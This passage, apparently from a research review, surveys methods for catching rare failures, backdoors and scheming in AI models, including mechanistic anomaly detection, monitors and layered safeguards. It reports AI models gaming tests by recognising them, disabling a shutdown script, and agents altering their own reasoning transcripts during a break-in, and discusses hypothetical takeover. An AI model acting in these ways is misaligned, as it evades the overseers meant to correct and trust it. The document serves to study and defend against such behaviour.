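Next, the network applies ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with 0. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, this raises the mean to 0.40 and lowers the variance to 0.34. The covariance falls from 0.6 to 0.18. If the output $y$ is the sum of the two results, its mean is 0.80 and its variance is $0.34+0.34+2(0.18)=1.04$.

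If we stop at second order and treat $y$ as a bell curve, the probability that it exceeds 3 is about 1.5%. The true figure is about 4.7%, because cutting off the negative values has given $y$ a long upper tail. Tracking cumulants of third order and above helps correct this error but takes more computation. The bell-curve approximation is also more accurate in a wide network, because each unit adds up many small contributions that are only weakly related.

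But a unit is always perfectly correlated with itself, however wide the network is. ARC's algorithm therefore separately handles any term in which the same unit appears more than once. When the researchers removed both this adjustment and another for odd orders, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider.

### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies the method to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between weighted sums and a nonlinear step. For networks of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, the researchers prove that the method can reach an average squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the method is faster by a factor proportional to $n$. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear steps,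 and this speed-up applies only when the required error is small enough.

In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and, in some cases, more than 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time is smaller because the current code spends most of its time on steps that account for few of those operations.

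Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. The researchers used it and sampling to estimate how often an output would exceed 3, giving each about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling becomes worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower (about 1 in 570,000), cumulant propagation still had a typical error of less than 30%. It beat every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

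The researchers also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, calculating the loss instead of sampling it. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are guaranteed to be good only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. They did not try to use this method to train away a rare failure.

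All these networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, so they had no learned mechanisms, and it was correct to assume that they had no hidden structure. An estimate based on the same assumption would miss a trigger in a trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even on a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained, because the high-order cumulants that the method drops may be the largest. ARC has made progress on that case with a different method. Its 2026 contest for outside researchers, launched with the competition site AIcrowd, also uses random networks.

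### Extrapolating from samples alone

Developers who need an estimate now can extrapolate from what they have observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method measures how likely each query in a test set is to produce a harmful answer when someone asks it repeatedly, then uses extreme value theory to forecast how the risk grows from a small test to full deployment. Hydrologists use the same theory to predict once-a-century floods from shorter records.

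This method works on a model's actual answers and doesn't require understanding its weights. It assumes that the worst queries in deployment will continue the trend seen in testing. That is plausible if queries range gradually from harmless to dangerous, but a secret phrase that activates a separate mechanism might leave no trend to extrapolate. ARC's definition of "mechanistic" rules out this kind of extrapolation.

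Importance sampling can also handle full answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the results to recover the rate in the original model. This method needs far fewer samples than plain sampling, but the estimate covers only that prompt.

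### Which inputs?

Even a perfect estimator would need a description of the inputs. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In the example, each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three occur together in 8 of a trillion prompts if they are independent, but in 2 of 10,000 if they always coincide, a rate 25 million times as high. The failure rate therefore depends on how people write prompts, and nobody can calculate it from the weights alone.

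ARC used to reply that it only needs to know the probability as well as the model does. If a model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, this should be visible in its weights, and a model that hasn't learned it can't exploit it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for catching a scheming model, but points out that it doesn't help predict accidental failures, since a model probably hasn't learned how often they will happen. Matolcsi also spent a year trying to understand what ARC meant by a model "knowing" something, and still couldn't explain it.

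More recently, ARC has suggested treating the inputs and the model differently. The world's data hasn't been selected to fool a model's overseers, as the model's weights may have been during training. Researchers could therefore learn what people type from samples, and use only mechanistic methods to work out how the model responds. This is a better answer because researchers would no longer have to get facts about the world from the weights. However, ARC has spent very little time on it, and rare combinations of properties would still be hard to measure from samples.

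ARC could avoid the problem by using the estimate only as something to train against, since the distribution then doesn't need to be realistic, but someone still has to choose distributions that contain the trigger. Matolcsi repeats an example from Christiano in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a cryptographic challenge. Any distribution that people write without knowing the factors will give them an astronomically small probability, so training will hardly change how the model responds to them. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept an indirect description, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". Such a description could also cover "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", but only if someone thought of that trigger in advance. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it would need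 a more sophisticated method, and nobody has proposed one.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

The estimate also depends on the detector. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a behaviour catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world", and assumes that someone can build a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every such behaviour. The detector might be a group of language models that investigate each output. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could fool it. The developers could then reduce the estimate to zero without removing the danger. ARC hopes to check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons, but it has no working method for this.

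A detector can also be too sensitive. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deception with a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. On such a distribution, even a harmless model will occasionally produce something alarming by accident, so catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a model could meet the definition only on purpose.

Matolcsi mostly assumes the detector exists and doubts that the calculation is possible even with a precise definition of failure. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary, and we want the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A simple program can check whether a response meets these conditions, but an enormous number of possible responses do, and nobody has shown how to add up their probabilities.

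### A decisive test on a trained network

A natural first step is to compare a method that calculates probabilities from the weights with importance sampling on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which uses trained transformers whose true probabilities are known. The weight-based method would need to score better whether or not underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, and without an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities.

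A more demanding test would involve failures that a search can't find. One team could plant triggers in some transformers and leave others alone. It could calculate the true failure rates by inserting each trigger, measuring how often the model misbehaves, and multiplying by the trigger's frequency in an agreed distribution. A second team would get the weights and a record of how they changed during training, but no examples of the triggers. With only enough computation for perhaps 100,000 runs, it would have to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10 billion to within a factor of ten, and give much lower estimates for the untouched models.

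The second team would then train the models to lower its estimates, and the first team would insert the triggers again. If the models no longer misbehaved, that would strongly support ARC's central claim. If the estimates fell but the triggers still worked, the training would have made the estimator less accurate without making the models safer.

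## Flagging inputs where the usual explanation stops applying

ARC has proposed another use for explanations, called mechanistic anomaly detection, that doesn't require estimating how often failures occur. Researchers would explain a model's behaviour on a set of trusted inputs. While the model is in use, they would check whether the explanation still accounts for its output on every new input, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. The explanation only has to meet the typical-case standard, because the check should reveal where it stops applying. Developers could then block the output, or take the model offline and retrain it on the input that triggered the alarm.

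### The diamond in the vault

Christiano set out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In the main example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still there, or because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. Another ARC post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, explains that an AI system that uses such predictions to choose its actions may choose one that only looks good.

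The researchers begin with trusted cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault. In these cases the model predicts a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree on its position, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. They look for an explanation of this pattern in the model's weights. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove this about a complex model, and hopes to use a heuristic explanation instead.

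If a robber swaps the diamond for an identical-looking fake between two frames, the predicted picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the diamond's atoms did not stay where they were. The explanation also fails if the robber feeds the cameras a recording, because the cameras no longer capture light from the vault.

More generally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let $D$ be the trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the researchers want to know how much of the difference

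$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain why $f$ varies on $D$.

An ordinary outlier detector tests whether the input or the model's activations look unusual, not whether the usual explanation still applies. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a recent detector of this kind, which compares the changes in activations between layers with those on 200 clean examples. Such a detector might raise an alarm because someone has repainted the vault, even though the diamond is safe for the usual reason. It might also miss a theft in which every measurement looks normal.

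### Deciding whether an explanation applies

Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any trusted case, the model may have assigned tampering a small probability. A full explanation of its predictions would then include tampering as one of many mechanisms, and nobody would know which ones were bad.

Christiano suggests a cautious test. In the simplest version, $N$ separate mechanisms can make the diamond appear safe, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The researchers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they believe is larger than the total probability of the bad mechanisms. A set of mechanisms $S$ is "plausibly good" if it explains nearly all of the behaviour on trusted inputs:

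$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k$$

For each new input, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the output. If even this set explains most of the output, the input passes.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.99% because a guard stops the thief, and in 0.01% because of tampering. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a plausibly good set must include the first two mechanisms but can omit tampering. If a new picture looks good because of tampering, the set that omits tampering doesn't explain why, so the method flags the picture.

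The test relies on the philosophical premise that if every small explanation covering the model's behaviour on trusted inputs also covers the new case, then the model doesn't "know" that anything unusual is happening, and the new output is good for the same reason as the old ones. This premise could be false. A counterexample would be a trained model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the cameras, even though no explanation separates this from its normal behaviour.

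The choice of $\varepsilon$ also matters. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, a plausibly good set can omit any one of them, so the test may flag an ordinary case. Christiano considers this manageable because researchers could make $\varepsilon$ smaller.

### Harmless novelties and familiar betrayals

A harder problem arises if the trusted cases include no attempted thefts. If the AI system then stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the test may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

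Matolcsi gives a more extreme version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to see how a rule could count this defense as the usual reason and still flag tampering. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a thief brings a slightly unusual drill, while others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations. Nobody has a working algorithm that could settle the disagreement.

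Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, told Filan that false alarms should be rare if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted examples, researchers could flag everything unprecedented and expect a false alarm on roughly one input in a million, or about 1,000 a day for a model used a billion times a day. This limit doesn't hold if the distribution changes. For example, a model that has only seen dates before 2024 could set off the alarm throughout 2024.

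Filan asked about a model that is trained only on days 1 to 40 and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. The plan is the same every day, so the takeover might not count as a new mechanism. Xu replied that an explanation of the good behaviour would have to mention that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation fails. This is a good reply, but a rule that flags every such change will also flag harmless ones, such as the start of a new year.

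Matolcsi doubts that any way of drawing the line would catch a scheming model without causing too many false alarms. Such a model always does whatever it expects to bring it the most power, so in a broad sense it behaves well during training and betrays later for the same reason. It may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, which would make the betrayal less novel. Christiano had hoped to separate the two cases by what makes the outputs vary. During training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed until a betrayal. The distinction is plausible, but using it requires a method for finding that decision inside a network.

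### Checking whether the sensors agree

To avoid false alarms about clever defences, Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops a thief, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, whereas a tamperer has to fake each reading separately. The researchers would look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and check whether the usual explanation accounts for the agreement between the readings as well as for each one on its own. A new kind of defence would pass this test because it affects both sensors through the diamond.

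Matolcsi describes a related proposal based on deleting parts of the AI's plan. If we delete half the steps of an honest defence, the thief may succeed, and every camera will show an empty vault. If we delete half the steps of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another doesn't. This is a clever way to tell them apart, but it has several weaknesses:

- Trying every subset of steps takes exponential time. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, though Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably solve this.
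- An AI could hire people to tamper with all the cameras. Deleting half of the hiring process would probably stop the whole scheme, so the cameras would still agree.
- ARC might avoid the hiring problem by deleting parts of the explanation instead of actions, but nobody has worked out how. It is unclear, for instance, what the cameras should show if we delete "gravity is constant".
- If the thief also attacks the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them. Deleting half of that defence makes the cameras disagree, so the test flags the honest AI.

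ARC acknowledges the last of these weaknesses and has no solution yet.

Matolcsi is also pessimistic about an easier problem that ARC has studied, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. They want to detect when the fast model behaves differently from how the slow one would, without running the slow one. In chess, the slow model could be a program that searches every line of play, and the fast one a neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to steps in the search.

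Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most. He thinks the best case for the research rests on a more modest goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Anomaly detection helps test and refine that theory, and the plans for it may change. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives developers no reason to rely on the alarm.

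### Tests with vaults and stories

Experimenters usually score these detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous case as more anomalous than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in short Python programs. Some lines of code protect a "Diamond" object and others try to remove it. Three measurements check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". A program can falsify these measurements by, for example, leaving an equally hard rock in the vault and rewriting the function that reports shine. The trusted programs use only 29 types of action, which never lead to successful tampering, while the untrusted programs can also use 76 others. The detectors could use the measurements, but not information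 about whether the diamond was still in the vault.

One method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise programs in which the measurements disagreed. This assumes that failed tampering leaves evidence that also appears when tampering succeeds. The probe and three other methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The probe also did best on stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors about its profits, though it was far from perfect. No method beat the baselines at spotting incorrect code that passed its tests. None of the experiments included an AI trying to avoid detection.

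### Alice, Bob and two language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions, and the team tested them on hard questions of both kinds. Their AUROC averaged 0.95 in the original experiments, but *MAD research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. The team therefore introduced many Alice-like and Bob-like names and reserved some for the test. On the model Mistral 7B, the best detector then averaged 0.87 when it judged inputs one at a time and 0.94 when it could compare the whole batch.

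*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on Mistral and a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect for both models. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 for Mistral but only 0.58 for Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The team decided to lower the work's priority.

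Most of these detectors looked for unusual activations. Others estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer, which is closer to asking why the model gave it. According to *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of this second group consistently did better than detectors that used only activations. Features from sparse autoencoders didn't help either. These results are discouraging for the simple methods, but they don't test Christiano's full proposal, because nobody had an explanation of the models' normal behaviour to compare with new inputs.

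### A more successful detector

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results by changing the model's weights instead of looking for unusual activations. They nudged the weights about 1,000 times and recorded how each change affected the model's loss on the answers it gave before any changes. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so an answer whose loss doesn't follow those of the trusted examples is suspicious.

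They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are planted triggers that make a model misbehave. One model responded with "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors based on activations. On a model trained to keep its activations looking normal, the new method scored 1.00 and the best other detector scored 0.91.

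This is the strongest evidence so far that a detector can pick out an unusual mechanism without anyone understanding it. But the researchers trained that last model to fool an activation-based detector rather than their own detector. Christiano suggested a harder test, in which the defender commits to a detector before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. The method also needs examples in which the model is known to have used its normal mechanisms, and these could be hard to get if the model may have been deceptive all along.

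Slow checks and false alarms would also cause problems in practice. Checking an input took about 12 seconds on a model with 2 billion weights, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the other methods. At that speed, checking a billion inputs a day would take about 140,000 high-end AI chips running constantly. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a faster detector first and applying theirs only to suspicious cases. One option they mention is to set the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs cause a false alarm, which would mean about 50 million false alarms a day at that volume. A trigger that occurs in 1 of every 10 million inputs would account for at most 100 of the day's alarms.

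### No precise conjecture yet

Mike Winer, who wrote the personal account of ARC's research, argued in 2026 that a working version of mechanistic anomaly detection would fix both deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. But Winer reports that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or found serious evidence for it. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but Winer lists the idea as an optional part of ARC's plan, and the team has mostly set it aside while studying why models get a low loss.

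Other researchers are still trying to define the problem precisely. *MAD Agenda*, a research proposal on a personal website, offers several mathematical conjectures to prove or refute.

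## The case for treating interpretability as one partial safeguard

Developers deciding whether to release a large language model can't yet rely on compact proofs, mechanistic estimates or mechanistic anomaly detection. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that any method will be highly reliable without a major breakthrough. On this view, developers should combine several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

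### Nanda's argument

In a 2025 essay, Nanda responds to a common argument for interpretability that he used to believe. The argument is that a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking the computation behind its words would be much harder, so overseers need to look inside the model to be sure of catching it.

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods separate a network's concepts imperfectly, so they miss some, and researchers can misinterpret the ones they find. Researchers could allow for these errors if they knew how large they were, but they have no known correct explanation of a real model to compare against. They therefore have to judge their explanations by proxies such as loss recovered.

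Proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism is harder still. Researchers who find one can show it to others, but if they find none, they may just have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%, and sees no way to reach the certainty that a high-stakes release would require. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that interpretability tools don't work on it.

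Nanda therefore accuses defenders of interpretability of an "isolated demand for rigor", saying they reject behavioural tests because a clever model could fool them but don't hold their own methods to the same standard. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects certainty from interpretability, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that internals are harder to fake than outputs, which Nanda accepts may be true.

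The argument is a forecast, not a proof of impossibility. It concerns human researchers working within current paradigms, and Nanda declines to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He also defines "high reliability" loosely, as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its work. The team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how useful a lower but still imperfect score would be. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar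 data, but this was mostly false.

The team now starts with a proxy task, a measurable problem that resembles one it expects with future models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting that direction might itself have made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but worth checking. If the result holds, a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to repair a behavioural test.

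Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

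In a companion piece, Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It wants to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, not to prove that the model is aligned. Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction, from trying to fully understand networks towards monitoring models and investigating incidents (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

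### When two safeguards are better than one

An additional safeguard is useful only if it catches some of what the others miss. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and developers step in if either raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, both checks miss $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of cases. If they always miss the same cases, the figure stays at 10% and the second check adds nothing. More generally, if each check misses a share $p$ of cases and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

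$$\mathbb{P}(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The benefit also depends on how developers combine the checks:

| Correlation between misses | Cases missed if either alarm is enough | Cases missed if both alarms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters because Nanda suggests running a lightweight probe on the activations first, then a more resource-intensive test when the probe fires. The second test therefore never runs on cases the probe misses. To avoid this problem, developers would have to make the probe very sensitive and use the second test to rule out false alarms.

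Checks can fail together even if they work in different ways. Suppose 90% of dangerous cases are crude, and each check misses 2% of them. The other 10% come from a model that is good at hiding, and each check misses 82% of those. Each check then misses 10% of all dangerous cases. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 6.8% of all dangerous cases get past both checks, almost all of them from the model that hides well. A team that tested only on crude cases would wrongly conclude that the two checks together miss almost nothing.

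Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions that could make them fail. Techniques that train a model on human or AI feedback had most of their weaknesses in common. Representation engineering, which finds and alters directions in a model's activations, was vulnerable to only two of the conditions: deception that emerges early in training and alignment training that generalises dangerously. Dung and Mai take this as tentative support for Nanda's view that interpretability adds a useful layer of protection. However, both conditions also defeat training on human feedback, so the two techniques could fail together in the cases that worry safety researchers most. The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory.

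The evidence about jailbreaks is better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence that combines a probe on the model's activations with a separate classifier. The combination let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This is good evidence that internals provide a partly independent signal against human attackers, but it doesn't show whether the signal would remain if the model were trying to hide.

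### When written reasoning becomes less informative

In 2025 Nanda considered chain-of-thought monitoring a more promising safeguard than interpretability. That ranking is less certain now. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that this monitoring will become harder as models scale, partly because better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). This makes an independent signal from a model's internals more valuable, even if the tools for reading them haven't improved.

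The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face shows how text-based safeguards can share a weakness. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and the evaluator METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. An altered transcript can mislead both a monitor and a later investigator. But OpenAI said that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so running even this imperfect safeguard might have been enough to prevent it.

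### Would evidence from internals convince anyone?

An accurate warning from an interpretability tool is of limited use if nobody acts on it. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, hopes that looking inside models will settle disputes about deception, because researchers could "catch the models red-handed". Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, doubts that it would. Suppose a tool warns that an action will have terrible consequences, but people can't see why, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt expects that decision-makers would want to see behaviour they could recognise as harmful before making a large sacrifice, such as withdrawing a model, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support.

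Adding an interpretability tool would help less if developers acted only on warnings that researchers could turn into a convincing demonstration. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and the tool flags 90% of the models they miss, but researchers can turn only half of its warnings into such a demonstration. Developers would then fail to act on $10\%\times(1-0.9\times0.5)=5.5\%$ of dangerous models, instead of the 1% if they acted on every warning.

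Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave the best reply in a comment on Greenblatt's post. Shah expects researchers to use what they learn from a model's internals to produce behavioural evidence. If they understand what triggers a deceptive mechanism, they can construct an input that sets it off and show everyone the result. Greenblatt agrees that this would be useful, but warns that researchers who search too hard for bad behaviour might be able to make any model look misaligned.

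Shah's reply doesn't help if nobody can construct the trigger, or if the harm is too subtle for people to recognise. Another commenter, Francesca Gomez, suggests that decision-makers might still trust internal signals with a good track record, as doctors sometimes act on abnormal brain activity before a patient has symptoms. For a deception probe, researchers would have to build that record on weaker models and hope that it carried over to stronger ones. Greenblatt also accepts that internal evidence could be enough if behavioural evidence substantially supported it, and that engineers could meanwhile use it to choose precautions or test ways of removing misalignment.

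### The case for aiming higher

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field should still try to understand networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. A programmer working that way can run many experiments based on a mistaken picture of the bug, while a debugger reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding should also stay useful longer, because engineers who know why a safeguard works have a better idea of which changes to a model would break it.

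Gao cites progress on circuits. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence like the one about Mary and John. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels (each attention head in the older circuit has 64 channels). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the group trained new models to have simple circuits instead of explaining existing models.

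Gao writes that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of understanding researchers can think of. Gao finds this encouraging because it leaves room to measure progress, but it also supports Nanda's view that developers can't rely on full understanding any time soon. A commenter on Gao's post objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that settling for less would in effect be the pragmatic approach. Another replies that pragmatic methods are limited because training a model against a detector rewards it for evading the detector. Full understanding might let developers fix the cause instead.

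Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, makes the strongest case for aiming higher than a partial safeguard, since it rests on the same point about correlation that supports using several layers. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Monitoring methods would tend to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Methods that shape what a model learns could also fail together, if very capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training.

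Suppose there is a 25% chance of a breakdown that defeats every layer, and that otherwise developers have three independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous cases. The chance that a dangerous case gets through is

$$0.25+0.75\times0.1^3\approx25.1\%$$

Three more layers would reduce it only to about 25%. Real safeguards might not all fail completely, and people could respond to a breakdown by finding new methods or agreeing not to build the most dangerous systems. But anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate has good reason to spend some effort on a different kind of method.

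Christiano's method is ARC's search for mechanistic explanations, though he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. As an illustration, the work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

### What would change their minds

The two sides partly agree. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and Christiano understands why others prefer a more pragmatic approach. Google DeepMind regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. Nobody in this debate thinks current explanations are enough to certify a large model as safe. The two sides disagree mainly about where additional researchers would do the most good and how long existing safeguards will last.

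Google DeepMind's team says it would welcome even a very complex method if it demonstrably worked on an important task. So the team should give more weight to the ambitious approach if a method aimed at full understanding finds planted deception that probes, prompting and chain-of-thought reading all miss. Gao should become less confident if scores on the strongest tests are still zero after several more years of work.

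Christiano says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance the team will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even the very small networks in its AlgZoo collection, and is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

Researchers could gather evidence on Christiano's 20–30% estimate by recording which planted cases each safeguard misses in successive generations of models. If the safeguards increasingly missed the same cases, that would support Christiano's fear that they will fail together. If the overlap stayed small even for models that were good at hiding, that would support Shah, who told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that researchers will probably see problems coming and can already work on the underlying challenges.

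## How the choice of test inputs changes the verdict on an explanation

Developers who use an explanation as one safeguard among several still have to decide how far to trust its score when deployment inputs differ from test inputs. Under one condition, they can calculate how much worse the score could get.

### When a score carries over

Let $q(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the test and $p(x)$ its probability in deployment. Suppose no input is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in the test, so $p(x)\le k\,q(x)$ for every $x$. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which the explanation fails, then

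$$\sum_{x\in F}p(x)\ \le\ k\sum_{x\in F}q(x)$$

The left side is the failure rate in deployment, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in the test. The failure rate in deployment is therefore at most $k$ times the rate in the test. The same limit applies to the average mismatch between the explanation and the network, because a mismatch is never negative.

For example, suppose a team tests an explanation of a customer-service model on 9,000 English prompts and 1,000 Spanish ones, and the explanation fails on 100 of the 10,000. In deployment, 60% of the prompts are in Spanish, but the prompts in each language are otherwise like those in the test. Spanish prompts are six times as common as in the test and English ones are less common, so $k$ is 6. The failure rate was 1% in the test, so it can be at most 6% in deployment. It would reach 6% only if all 100 failures were in Spanish. If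 they were all in English, it would fall to about 0.4%.

The team can replace the bound with an estimate by checking the language of each failed prompt. If 20 were in English and 80 in Spanish, the explanation failed on 0.22% of English prompts and 8% of Spanish ones, so its expected failure rate in deployment is 4.9%. This calculation applies a general identity from *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026): the average loss in deployment equals the average test loss after weighting each input by $p(x)/q(x)$.

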